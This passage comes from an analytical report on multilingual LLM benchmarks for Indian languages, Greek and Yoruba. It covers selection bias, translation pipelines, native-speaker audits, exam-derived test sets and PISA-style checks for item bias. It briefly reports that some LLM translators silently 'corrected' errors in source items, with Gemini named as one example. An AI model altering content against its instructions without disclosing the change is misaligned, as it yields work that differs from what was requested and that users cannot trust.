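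With 2,278 questions, the standard error of each score is at most about 1 percentage point, so GPT-5's 0.6-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be chance. The filter probably lowered GPT-5's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.6-point lead over o3 is even harder to interpret, because a selection penalty of that size is quite plausible.

OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track improvement within a family of models. This avoids unfair comparisons with competitors, but it doesn't remove the selection effect. If B in the example above were A's successor and no better than A, the rise from 19% to 33% would look like progress. Similarly, o3 was used to filter the whole set and GPT-5 only part of it, so some of the rise from 28.1% to 34.9% may come from the filter. The rise from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o is more convincing, because GPT-4o scored 8 points higher even though it was used to filter the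 questions and GPT-4 Turbo was not.

OpenAI had discarded the questions that its models handled well, so the low scores do not mean that GPT-5 knew only a third of what there is to know about Indian culture. GPT-5 scores 91 on Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language* leaderboard, which comes from a separate multilingual index. The two scores differ in subject, format, grading and question selection, and IndQA's covers all twelve languages, so culture alone can't explain the gap of more than 50 points.

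OpenAI also warns against comparing IndQA scores between languages. As in TyDi QA, each language has its own questions, and IndQA's grading criteria may be stricter in one language than in another. With 190 questions, chance alone gives a standard error of up to 3.6 points. The filter probably hides some of the real difference between languages too. If the panel is weak in Odia, it fails even easy Odia questions, and they stay in the test. In Hindi, where the panel is likely to be stronger, mostly hard questions remain. This would bring the two languages' scores closer together.

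Outside researchers could check many of these points if they had the questions and the models' original responses. The news site Parameter made a similar argument at the launch, writing that the benchmark's success depends on public access to the data and transparent leaderboards.

### The Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite and its audits

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat wanted to test mathematics, science, coding, chat, translation and other abilities in many languages. Writing new questions for all of these in every language would have cost too much, so they translated established English tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (programming). For questions about India itself, they added existing Indian test sets. The team describes translation as a first step, not a substitute for original questions by Indian writers.

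Before reusing the Indian sets, the team audited two of them. In MILU, which takes its questions from Indian exams, they dropped 3,567 questions and repaired 751. Most of the dropped questions were incomplete, and 480 lacked a figure or passage. Three models scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned version.

The other was IndicIFEval, the instruction-following test mentioned earlier. Its faults were in the scoring code. For 2,171 items, the code never enforced one of the instructions. For another 379, it replaced a letter from an Indian script with a random Latin one. If a prompt required a Tamil letter to appear a certain number of times, the code counted the Latin letter instead and still returned a normal-looking score. The natively written part of IndicIFEval had substantially more flagged items than the translated part, so native writing did not guarantee quality here.

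Translation introduced different mistakes. The team had leading LLMs translate ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with a generic prompt. The results were mostly fluent, but some had become different questions:

- The word "except" could become weaker or disappear, which reverses the correct answer.
- "Observation", "prediction", "conclusion", "theory" and "hypothesis" are five separate options in one question, but a translator may use the same everyday word for several of them.
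- In a genetics question, the options R, rr, Rr and RR can become identical in a script that has no capital letters.
- A "substring" is an unbroken piece of a text and a "subsequence" may skip characters. A translation that blurs the two asks for a different program.
- Some models noticed a mistake in the English item and silently corrected it, so the translation no longer matched the original.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated each item as a whole, which keeps the options distinct and consistent with the question. Global PIQA had Gemini translate questions and options separately to prevent unwanted corrections, whereas NVIDIA and AI4Bharat relied on instructions and later checks to prevent them.

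### Translating, judging and repairing

The team wrote separate prompts for each benchmark, because a mathematics problem and a programming task need different protection. They tried each prompt on a small sample, read the output and revised the prompt until the main recurring errors were gone. Most of the important revisions concerned preserving the task (numbers, code, the order of the options) more than fluency. The full process then ran as follows:

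1. An LLM translated the item, with instructions on which parts to leave unchanged.
2. A program checked the structure, such as the number and order of the options.
3. An LLM judge compared the translation with the English. It gave a score out of 100 and marked each error with its location, type and severity.
4. Items that scored at least 98 passed. For the others, an LLM received the list of errors and changed only the marked words.
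5. The judge scored the corrected items again.
6. Native speakers reviewed every item that still failed, together with a random 20% of those that had passed.

On the first attempt, 89.8% of the items passed. Of those sent for correction, 54.9% improved and 48.5% then passed. The number of items the judge rated as having major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes a second pipeline with similar steps, which produced about 2.8 trillion tokens of translated text for training models. Its pass mark was 75 instead of 98. For the twelve languages that the paper classes as high-resource, a single model, Gemma-4-31B, translated the documents, judged them and rewrote the weak ones, and the pipeline dropped any that failed again. People read only samples. The paper's most detailed figures by language, such as first-attempt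 pass rates of 93% for Hindi and 57% for Kannada, describe this training data, not the test questions.

### What native speakers found

The reviewers compared each English item with its translation and assessed whether the question's meaning and purpose had survived. They found that the automatic judge had wrongly accepted 26.9% of the items it passed. Among the items it still rejected after correction, 54.8% needed changes and the rest were acceptable as they stood. The judge's verdict is therefore informative but weak, since a rejected item was only about twice as likely to need work as an accepted one, even with a pass mark of 98.

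Out of every 1,000 items, about 947 pass automatically, either at once or after correction, and 53 don't. Reviewers read those 53 and about 189 of the others, which leaves about 758 that no native speaker has read. The released suite includes the reviewers' corrections, but if 26.9% of the unread items are invalid, it still contains roughly 200 invalid translations per 1,000 items.

This estimate depends on what the 20% sample was drawn from. The paper's text describes a sample of all items that passed, but the caption of its pipeline diagram describes 20% of the *corrected* items that passed, or only about 10 in every 1,000. If the caption is right, the 26.9% applies only to corrected translations, and nobody has measured the error rate among the great majority that passed the first time.

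An invalid translation doesn't always produce a wrong score, though. The most common remaining faults were English technical terms left untranslated or just respelled in the Indian script, mistranslations, and missing or repeated content. A model can often solve a problem despite an English term in a Hindi sentence. Gemma-4-31B scores 97.8% on the translated MATH-500 problems and 99.7% on the translated HumanEval tasks, which would be impossible if a fifth of those items were unanswerable. Serious errors must therefore be rare in these two tests or concentrated in others.

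The results vary widely by language. Reviewers edited 82.0% of the Punjabi items they saw and 35.2% of the Odia ones. In Nepali they edited 60.3% but judged 95.9% valid, so they must have edited many translations that they considered acceptable. Validity was lowest in Tamil (46.6%) and Urdu (49.2%).

At face value, the percentages mean that more than half of the reviewed Tamil items failed to preserve the original question. Part of the difference from Nepali may come from the reviewers, since one person may fail an item for an awkward term that another would fix. The team doesn't report how many people reviewed each language or how often they agreed. The share of difficult items in the reviewed set may also differ between languages. A second review could sensibly start with Tamil and Urdu, but these percentages don't reliably rank the languages by translation quality.

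### People and time

OpenAI's 261 experts produced 2,278 finished questions, or about nine each. Their workload was larger than that, because they also drafted the questions that the filter removed, wrote criteria and ideal answers, and reviewed one another's items. OpenAI doesn't report their hours or the cost.

By the calculation above, native speakers read about 240 of every 1,000 items in the translated tests, and the rest needed no human reading beyond the samples used to develop the prompts. Checking a translation is usually quicker than writing a difficult question with a marking scheme. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat thank SuperAnnotate, a data-annotation company, for supporting the reviews, but don't say how many reviewers there were, how many hours they worked or what the reviews cost. They report that translation took 0.335 GPU-hours per million English tokens, down from 0.835 before they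 optimised it. That figure is for the training data and excludes judging and rewriting.

The two approaches differ most when adding a language. OpenAI would have to find new specialists in up to ten fields to extend IndQA. The translated suite's team could reuse the English items and most of the prompts, and would mainly need reviewers. This saves less work if the new language turns out like Tamil, where checking a sample isn't enough and someone may have to read everything.

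### Indian content or a common scale

The translated tests are parallel, so researchers can compare scores across languages, which they cannot do with IndQA. On MATH-500, the strongest models' scores differ by at most about three points across twelve Indian languages. This is good evidence that these models can do this kind of mathematics almost equally well in all twelve. It also suggests that the Tamil translations don't have widespread serious errors, which should have lowered the Tamil score by more than three points.

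The common scale measures performance on material that people chose for English-language tests. Even arithmetic problems are not entirely culturally neutral. The team cites Tomar and colleagues, who found consistent differences in scores when they changed the cultural setting of GSM8K problems but kept the mathematics the same. Translation is the wrong method for testing knowledge of Indian food, law or religion, because the English tests contain few questions about Indian life.

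A model's score on a translated test can be a poor guide to how well it answers questions about India. Sarvam-30B, from an Indian company, scores 95.5% on translated MATH-500, just over two points behind Gemma-4-31B. On the Indian-language version of IndicQuest-v2, a test of facts about India, it scores 36.6 and Gemma scores 61.8. Because mathematics and factual recall are different abilities in any language, these results don't isolate the difference between translated and local questions.

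IndicQuest-v2, an existing Indian set in the suite, partly combines Indian content with a common scale. According to *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), it has 3,471 questions on subjects such as history, law, art and sport. An LLM was instructed to write difficult, India-specific questions with answers of one to five words, copied exactly from a text. This is much cheaper than hiring specialists, but it favours facts that fit into a few words over the reasoning that IndQA's experts tried to test.

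NVIDIA and AI4Bharat report separate scores for the questions in English and in Indian languages. Gemma-4-31B drops only from 65.4 to 61.8, while Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a model of similar size, drops from 52.9 to 28.2. Nemotron evidently learned many of these facts but can't use them well in Indian languages. OpenAI could run the same comparison on IndQA, since every question has an English translation. A model that failed a question in both Tamil and English would probably lack the knowledge, while failing only in Tamil would more likely point to trouble with the language.

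## Greek: questions taken from local exams

School, university and licensing exams cover local law, history and institutions, and native speakers usually write them. A research team that reuses these exams doesn't have to translate English tests or recruit specialists, as OpenAI did for IndQA.

*GreekMMLU* (Zhang, Konomi and colleagues, 2026) has 21,805 multiple-choice questions from Greek exams and other local sources, covering 45 subjects, with two to four options each. The sources include school and university tests, driving theory, citizenship tests, vocational training and public-sector recruitment. The team used only material with an open licence or terms that allow educational reuse. One question asks who Aeolus was (the god of the winds), and another who directed the film *Dogtooth*.

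### From exam papers to test items

The team built the set in five steps:

1. Programs collected exams from public Greek testing sites, as web pages, PDFs and Word files.
2. Other software extracted the text, using character recognition for scanned pages.
3. Two Claude models repaired garbled Greek and mathematical notation, with instructions to preserve the original meaning.
4. The team standardised characters and punctuation. The Greek question mark, for example, looks like an English semicolon.
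5. After the team had removed personal information, five native speakers with graduate degrees reviewed the questions.

The third step carries some risk, because a model may silently "correct" a question, as Gemini did with wrong options in Global PIQA.

The team assumed official sources were reliable and inspected all of the roughly 4,400 questions from unofficial ones, finding errors in 3.8%. They then checked another 8,000 drawn at random from all sources. Three experts later checked 5% of the questions in every subject and estimated that about 2% were faulty. The team corrected the faults they found, but if the unsampled questions had the same fault rate, about 320 of the 16,857 published questions would still be faulty.

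### High scores on Greek subjects

The table gives accuracy on the published questions, without worked examples in the prompt. The "Greek-specific" column covers Greek history, mythology and traditions.

| Model | All subjects | Greek-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 79.7% | 84.7% |
| Llama-Krikri-8B-Instruct | 66.5% | 74.7% |
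| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.6% | 64.8% |
| Random guessing | 30.4% | 31.6% |

Krikri, a model adapted to Greek, beats a general model of the same size by 7 points overall and by 10 points on the Greek-specific subjects. This suggests that Greek training helps most with local material.

Every model in the table scores higher on the Greek-specific subjects than on the others, although Zhang and colleagues describe the Greek-specific subjects as consistently harder. One likely reason is that people all over the world write about Greek mythology. Another is that 469 of the 689 Greek history questions come from primary-school material. The 381 questions labelled "Greek Traditions" also have less to do with tradition than the label suggests, since the paper lists their content as food safety, baking science and culinary operations. A high Greek-specific score is therefore weak evidence that a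 model knows how people in Greece live.

### INCLUDE and its regional labels

Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) had already applied the same method to 44 languages in *INCLUDE*. They asked native speakers, student organisations and regional associations for exams, and gathered 197,243 questions in total, including about 40% from earlier datasets. Native speakers compared the newly extracted questions with the originals, removed any that needed a picture or table, and added missing reading passages.

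The team sorted the exams into four groups:

- Region-agnostic (34.4% of questions): the answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics.
- Explicitly regional (18.8%): the exam covers local laws, procedures or licences.
- Cultural (16.4%): the exam covers a region's own history, language or customs, such as Armenian history.
- Implicitly regional (30.4%): the content may vary by region, as in world history or marketing.

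Each label applies to a whole exam, so a question about a local battle in a world history exam counts as implicitly regional. History still allows a useful comparison. Among languages with both national and world history exams, GPT-4o did better on world history in all but Telugu. Missing local knowledge is a plausible cause, but national history exams may simply be more detailed.

An overall score depends heavily on which exams the team happened to find. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 87.8% on GreekMMLU but 71.5% on INCLUDE's Greek questions. About half of those questions came from professional exams, where it scored 58.6%, compared with 84% to 89% in other fields. Its overall score in Hindi was 75.1%, with 91.5% on health subjects and 57.7% on licensing exams. The 16-point difference between the two native Greek exam sets is a good reason to report scores by subject.

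*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, November 2026) extended the collection to 91 languages, 32 of them African. It has more than 220,000 questions, including 2,279 in Greek, 4,804 in Hindi and 1,346 in Yoruba. Contributors could choose between co-authorship and a fee of $0.50 to $0.70 per question. At those rates, 1,000 questions cost about $650 before bonuses.

GPT-5.5 labeled each question in the new version individually as region-agnostic, region-conditional, region-anchored or region-embedded. The answer to a region-conditional question, such as one about the speed limit, depends on the place. A region-anchored question concerns a well-documented fact about a place, while the answer to a region-embedded question, such as one about a folk instrument, appears mainly in local sources. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 agreed with human annotators 79.5% of the time, about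 as often as two annotators agreed with each other (76%).

These labels help explain the high Greek-specific scores. GPT-5.5 answers 86.1% of region-anchored questions correctly and 72.5% of region-embedded ones. Aeolus appears in English encyclopedias, so a question about him would presumably count as region-anchored.

Official answer keys are a strength of exams, but only if they are extracted correctly. The best model scores only 31.7% on INCLUDE-2.0's 350 Galician questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Galician is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, in which GPT-4o scored 76% and 84% on the first INCLUDE. The low Galician score seems more likely to come from answers matched to the wrong questions than from models being unable to read Galician.

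### Asking in Greek or in English

Exam questions can also help to show whether a model lacks local knowledge or just struggles with the language. In June 2026, GreekMMLU's lead author and a partly different team published a study of 13 languages and 79 models. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, used two groups of questions:

- Culture-neutral: 2,058 questions from Global MMLU, in English and in translation.
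- Culture-specific: questions from local exam sets, in the original language and in English translation. There were 785 in Greek, from GreekMMLU, and 1,000 in Hindi, from MILU.

Claude Sonnet 4 translated the exam questions into English. Native speakers then kept only the well-translated questions that required local knowledge. They rated 0.1% of the translations from Greek and 1.6% of those from Hindi as poor.

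Since the two groups differ in difficulty, the team did not compare raw percentages. They used the Rasch model, which gives each question a difficulty b and each language model an ability θ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A question keeps the same b in both languages, so any difference between languages appears in θ. The team estimated θ separately for each language and group of questions, then calculated three gaps:

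- GlobalGap = θ(neutral, local language) − θ(neutral, English)
- LocalGap = θ(cultural, local language) − θ(cultural, English)
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap is meant to measure how much better the model handles English in general. Subtracting it from LocalGap should leave any advantage the local language has in bringing out local knowledge. Positive values favour the local language.

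| | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, average of general models | −0.77 | −0.26 | +0.51 |
| Greek, Krikri-8B | −0.44 | +0.39 | +0.83 |
| Greek, Meltemi-7B | −0.47 | +0.48 | +0.94 |
| Average for Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish and Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |

Suppose a general model correctly answers 80% of both culture-neutral questions and questions about Greek culture when asked in English. In Greek, it would correctly answer about 65% of the culture-neutral questions and 76% of the cultural ones. Krikri and Meltemi, which are adapted to Greek, do better on cultural questions in Greek than in English. For the group that includes Hindi, the choice of language makes little difference on average.

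Asking in the local language also tended to help in Chinese and French, with models from the relevant region, and with the four closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the model-language combinations in the main results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have local knowledge that their weak language skills hide.

The direction of translation is another possible explanation. Any damage from translation lowers the local-language score on the neutral questions, which were originally in English, and the English score on the cultural questions, which were originally in the local language. Both effects raise KnowledgeGap, even if the local language gives no special access to knowledge. Discarding poor translations reduces this problem but can't remove it, because even good translations differ from original writing.

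A better control would be culture-neutral questions also written in the local language. INCLUDE-2.0 has these, which it calls region-agnostic, along with GPT-5.5's English translations of all its questions. GPT-5.5 scores 2.7 points higher in the original language on region-agnostic questions and 9.1 points higher on region-embedded ones. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the differences are 5.6 and 11.9 points. Local knowledge can't explain an advantage on region-agnostic subjects such as mathematics, so part of the effect probably comes from translation. The larger advantage on region-embedded questions is consistent with models having better access to local knowledge in the original language, but cultural terms may also lose more of their meaning in translation, and people did not check all of the English versions.

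Weak language skills are a problem for smaller models. On INCLUDE-2.0's regional questions, 18 of the 20 open-weight models (those with downloadable parameters) did better in English.

### Public exams and training data

A model trained on an exam and its answers may remember them, which would raise its score without showing wider knowledge. Zhang and colleagues argue that many of GreekMMLU's questions came from PDFs and Word files, which standard web collections usually miss. This lowers the risk, but AI developers can extract text from PDFs too, and Zhang and colleagues accept that some overlap with training data is possible.

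Romanou and colleagues tried to measure the problem in the first INCLUDE with a method that uses a model's word probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data. The method flagged 29% of the test sample for Llama-3.1-8B and 2% for Aya Expanse 8B. Llama's rate was 25% for the newly collected questions, so it must have been nearly 40% for the questions from existing datasets, which made up about a third of the sample. These rates are rough because the team had set the method's threshold on a different kind of text. The comparison suggests that collecting new exams reduces exposure but leaves a lot of it.

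Some teams also withhold questions. INCLUDE's team first published two samples and planned to release the rest in batches. GreekMMLU has 4,948 private questions for its leaderboard, and models' scores on these correlate almost perfectly with their scores on the public questions. The GreekMMLU team presents this correlation as support for a leaderboard that resists contamination.

The correlation doesn't rule out contamination, because the public and private questions come from the same exams, and a model that had memorised those exams would do well on both. The private questions can reveal training on the published benchmark, which would raise only the public score. Detecting training on the exams themselves would require papers written after the model's training cutoff. This should be feasible in some subjects, because many exams are new every year.

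### Beyond the syllabus

Exams test what an authority wants candidates to know. Nearly half of GreekMMLU's published questions come from professional exams and only about 5% from universities. The questions are mostly in standard Modern Greek, with little dialect or informal speech. Driving and citizenship tests cover some practical matters, but few examiners ask how to behave at a name-day party or what to do when a landlord won't return a deposit.

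DemosQA, a dataset from IMISLab, takes its questions from r/greece, a Greek forum on Reddit. Each question has four candidate answers, and users' votes determine the best one. People really asked these questions, but the top-voted answer can be funny or popular rather than correct. Exam boards are usually more dependable on facts, although Romanou and colleagues warn that in history, religion and politics an official answer key may present one authority's view as the only correct answer.

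Scores on exam sets, like those on TyDi QA and IndQA, can't be compared between languages, and INCLUDE-2.0 advises against it. The Nordic and Baltic case examines whether translated MMLU ranks models in the same order as local exams do.

Many languages have few formal exams or none, because schools and licensing bodies use a national or former colonial language instead. All 11,045 of INCLUDE-2.0's questions from Indonesia are in Indonesian, even though Javanese and Sundanese each have tens of millions of speakers. The collection does include 13 languages from Nigeria, so a determined search can find material in languages other than the largest ones.

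That material needs especially careful checking. The tested models as a group did no better than chance, in either the original language or English, on 30% of the regional questions from Nigeria and 34% of those from Ghana, compared with 13.6% across all countries. Romanou and colleagues interpret these questions as testing facts that current models probably don't know. But the models did significantly worse than chance on about half of them. Either a tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key could cause that, and only people who know the language and the subject can tell which.

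## Yoruba and other African languages: English tests translated by people

Where local exams are scarce or have doubtful answer keys, researchers often translate an English test instead. Several teams have paid people to do this for Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, mainly in Nigeria. The methods are older than LLMs, because international school assessments have long had to give the same test in many languages.

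### How PISA adapts a test

PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took it in 2025, according to its organiser, the OECD. For the 2022 round, the OECD first assessed how easy the English questions would be to translate, then prepared source versions in English and French. Most of the material then went through three steps:

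1. Two translators worked independently from the source versions.
2. A third person reconciled their translations into a single text.
3. An outside verifier, a native speaker of the language of instruction, compared that text with the source.

Two translators working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a third person can look for errors where their drafts differ. A reviewer who sees only one draft may accept a fluent sentence that has lost part of its meaning.

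Even a careful translation can change a question's difficulty. PISA therefore also checks for differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder or easier in one group than in others for students of equal ability. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model behind the check, an extension of the Rasch formula from the Greek case:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

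As before, θ is ability and b is difficulty. The added term, a, measures how sharply the item separates stronger students from weaker ones. Analysts first fit one a and one b per item for all countries and languages together. They then compare the predicted share of right answers with the actual share in each group. Here is an invented item in two countries:

| Ability on the whole test | Predicted | Country A | Country B |
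|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 29% | 10% |
| Middle | 60% | 61% | 35% |
| High | 85% | 84% | 65% |

Country A may have many weak students and a low average, but its students do about as well as predicted at each level of ability. In country B, students at every level do 20 to 25 points worse than predicted. If a third of them are at each level, the mean deviation is about −22 points. PISA also calculates the root mean square deviation, which squares the gaps before averaging so that positive and negative gaps at different levels can't cancel out.

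PISA keeps such an item but gives it separate values of a and b in country B. The item still helps tell strong students from weak ones there, but it no longer links country B to the international scale. In 2022, 35 of 87 reading items needed separate values in Viet Nam, and the OECD published the country's reading results with a warning.

The check doesn't show why an item is unusually hard. The translation may be wrong, or local schools may not teach the topic. It also can't detect a problem that affects every item equally. If stiff wording made the whole test slightly harder in one language, the scores would look the same as if the students were weaker.

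LLM researchers have far fewer test-takers than PISA, which asks most countries for 6,300 students. The projects described below tested between 3 and 32 models, many of them closely related. Zhang and colleagues compared Greek and English using 79 models, but they assumed that each question was equally difficult in both languages, which is what this check would test.

### IrokoBench

Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, translated parts of three English tests into African languages, 17 in all:

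- AfriXNLI has 600 sentence pairs from XNLI, the test of natural language inference.
- AfriMGSM has the 250 school mathematics problems from MGSM.
- AfriMMLU has 500 questions from MMLU, 100 in each of five subjects.

A coordinator for each language recruited professional translators, then reviewed their work and corrected poor sentences. The translators were paid only after this review. In Nigeria, translating 1,020 XNLI pairs cost about $356, or 35 cents a pair. The Ewe, Lingala and Wolof translators worked from French, which they knew better than English, so their AfriMMLU questions went through two translations.

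As a further check, software estimated the quality of each translation on a scale from 0 to 1. Most scores were above 0.7, but Lingala, Twi and Wolof averaged about 0.5. Adelani and colleagues disregarded these three results because the software's underlying model had not been trained on those languages. Unlike PISA, they had no second, independent translation to compare with the first.

The table gives the Yoruba results for the best model overall and the best open-weight model. For the "via English" columns, Meta's translation model NLLB first translated the Yoruba questions into English.

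| Test | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Yoruba | GPT-4o, via English | Gemma 2 27B, English | Gemma 2 27B, Yoruba | Gemma 2 27B, via English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI | 89.2% | 64.5% | 53.5% | 67.8% | 42.5% | 50.2% |
| AfriMGSM | 84.0% | 62.0% | 47.2% | 85.6% | 22.4% | 48.4% |
| AfriMMLU | 87.4% | 61.2% | 52.4% | 75.6% | 41.0% | 52.6% |

Gemma performed so poorly in Yoruba that even a flawed English translation helped, while GPT-4o did better with the Yoruba text. GPT-4o solved 84% of the original English mathematics problems but only 47% after they had been translated into Yoruba and back, which shows how much meaning could be lost in translation.

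These scores come from 2024 models and are out of date. The best model of early 2026 scored 93% in Yoruba on Global PIQA's translated questions. Those everyday questions about objects are easier than much of AfriMMLU, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure progress exactly, but 61% would be a poor guide to what a current model can do in Yoruba.

IrokoBench's Lingala result on AfriXNLI looks like an error in the data. AfriXNLI has three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33%. All five models in the paper's main comparison scored between 32% and 34% in Lingala, and they did no better after translation into English. Yet GPT-4o scored 61.0% on AfriMMLU in Lingala, almost the same as in Yoruba, and 51.2% on AfriMGSM. A model that can solve mathematics problems in a language should do better than chance at comparing two sentences in it. Adelani and colleagues attribute low scores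 in Lingala and several other languages to a shortage of text on the web, but here it is more likely that the Lingala sentences were matched with the wrong labels, perhaps through a misplaced spreadsheet column. The PISA check uses the same reasoning, which needs only a few models here because the mismatch seems to affect the whole Lingala dataset.

### Y-NQ: one question, two encyclopedias

A reading test can ask the same question about an existing text in each language, instead of using translated passages. Costa-jussà, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for English and Yoruba in *Y-NQ*. They started from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in English Wikipedia, and looked for Yoruba Wikipedia articles on the same topics.

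Most of the material was unusable. The team found 2,855 matching Yoruba pages and kept 664 after removing very short ones and cleaning the text. Native-speaking annotators then found that 456 of these did not answer the question. Many articles contained long stretches of English, and some were ungrammatical or made no sense. The annotators discarded the worst and corrected those with only a little English. The finished set has 358 questions and answers on 208 Yoruba documents.

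The English documents are also much longer, averaging 10,363 words compared with 430 for the Yoruba ones. The English reference answers average 114 words and the Yoruba ones 33. For 26 questions, the annotators found a correct answer in the Yoruba article and an incorrect one in the English article. Eight of the incorrect English answers remain in the dataset because the team left the original English material unchanged.

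Models wrote a paragraph in answer to each question, and ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, compared it with the reference:

| Model | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| o1-mini | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Costa-jussà and colleagues argue that the true gap in reading ability is larger, because finding an answer in a short article should be easier. This is reasonable, but a model's paragraph is more likely to share words with a 114-word reference answer than with a 33-word one, so some of the English advantage may come from the scoring.

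The paper reports that performance falls by a factor of 2.5 in Yoruba when the documents are of similar length. This figure is based on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words and falls from 0.23 to 0.09. ROUGE-1 falls less on the same documents, from 0.45 to 0.32. The comparison uses only six documents, which is far too few to settle the size of the gap.

The sample entry printed in the paper mixes up two questions. Its English question asks for Nigeria's first president, while its Yoruba question asks what "ky" stands for in the Cayman Islands. The short answers in both languages name the president, Nnamdi Azikiwe, but the long English answer is about the Cayman Islands' internet domain. This may be only a mistake in preparing the table. If the data contain similar mix-ups, a model that answers the Yoruba question correctly will get almost no credit.

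### Global MMLU's cultural labels

Global MMLU combines professional, community and machine translation, so its quality varies by language. The Yoruba version is one of the better ones because its text comes from MMMLU, for which OpenAI hired professional translators. The Hausa and Igbo versions are unreviewed machine translations. The case of twenty European languages, below, covers the effects of this kind of translation.

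Even a good translation of MMLU tests what an American student might have to know. To measure how many questions depend on culture, Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects and had at least three annotators tag each one. They counted a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators gave it the same tag, and 792 of the 2,850 questions qualified. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags and African cultures for 1.1%. The share of sensitive questions ranged from about 3% in science and mathematics to 68% in the humanities. Every sampled question in "Moral Scenarios" counted as sensitive because the instructions refer to moral standards in the United States.

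The annotators worked from the English text, and the project then copied their labels to the other 41 languages. A question labeled culturally sensitive therefore depends on some particular culture, which may be the reader's own. For example, a question about Lagos would count as culturally sensitive even in Yoruba.

The team ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the questions labelled culturally sensitive and on the rest. Compared with the overall ranking, the ranking on the unlabelled questions had an average of 3.4 changes per language, totalling 3.7 places. The ranking on the sensitive questions had 5.7 changes, totalling 7.3 places. Part of this difference arises because the unlabelled questions make up 72% of the full set, which keeps their ranking close to the overall one. The sensitive group is also smaller, so chance affects its ranking more.

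The smaller Global MMLU Lite avoids both problems, with 200 questions of each kind per language. Singh and colleagues report that rankings still changed more on the sensitive questions, especially in low-resource languages. With equal numbers of each kind, models also scored lower on the sensitive questions. They had scored higher on them in the full set, where these questions come largely from the humanities and social sciences, in which models do well.

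The project also compared human and machine translations of the sensitive questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. In French, models generally did better on the human version. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine version. Singh and colleagues suggest that these models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text, so the machine version's wording was more familiar. The software may also have left more English terms in place, or the human translators may have used less common words or made mistakes. Bilingual readers could distinguish between these explanations by checking the questions that a model got right in only one version.

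### Three annotators for every item

*BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used much more human labour per item. It tests reasoning, coding, instruction-following and other abilities in 17 languages, including Swahili but not Yoruba. Google Translate or GPT-4o produced a first draft from English. Except in tasks with very long documents, three native speakers then each corrected every item independently. Programs checked the formal requirements, and another LLM scored the translations and listed errors for the annotators to fix, over at least three rounds.

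This left three finished versions of each item. A fourth annotator was supposed to choose the best but tended to pick whichever came first. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the versions were so good that they were hard to tell apart. Showing people the versions in all six orders would have cost too much, so the team had GPT-4o-mini choose instead. It compared two versions, then compared the winner with the third, each time in both orders.

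In PISA, a third person can combine the best parts of two translations. BenchMAX instead chose one whole version, even if another worded an answer option better. The extra annotators gave the team alternatives, but any mistake in the chosen version stayed in the test.

The team also ran models on raw machine translations. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over the languages:

| Task | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini | BenchMAX version |
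|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 66.9 | 53.5 | 76.2 |
| Code completion | 47.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Science questions | 33.7 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Choosing a software tool | 23.0 | 43.7 | 44.3 |

Compared with the better of the two raw translations, the full process added about 9 points on instruction-following and at most 1.5 on the other tasks. If an instruction-following prompt forbids the word "fuel", the scoring program has to look for the translation of "fuel" used in the prompt. Huang and colleagues put markers around such words before translation so that software could find them afterwards. Some of the 9 points may therefore come from the markers rather than the annotators.

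They conclude that testing models on raw machine translations underestimates their ability. Their averages fit that conclusion, but the Yoruba results from Global MMLU showed the opposite, so a higher score alone is not evidence of a better translation.

### Missing terms and tone marks

Some technical terms are hard to translate however many translators a team hires. Many African schools teach technical subjects only in English or French, so an expert may never have used a Yoruba word for a concept such as price elasticity. The translator can borrow the English term, describe the idea in several words or invent a term. Each choice produces a slightly different question, and an invented term may be as unfamiliar to a Yoruba economist as to a model.

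Adelani and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing five MMLU subjects that they considered internationally relevant and simpler to translate. Even so, GPT-4o's losses in Yoruba were uneven:

| Subject | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 88% | 80% |
| International law | 90% | 75% |
| Global facts | 67% | 42% |
| High-school geography | 93% | 53% |
| High-school microeconomics | 98% | 51% |

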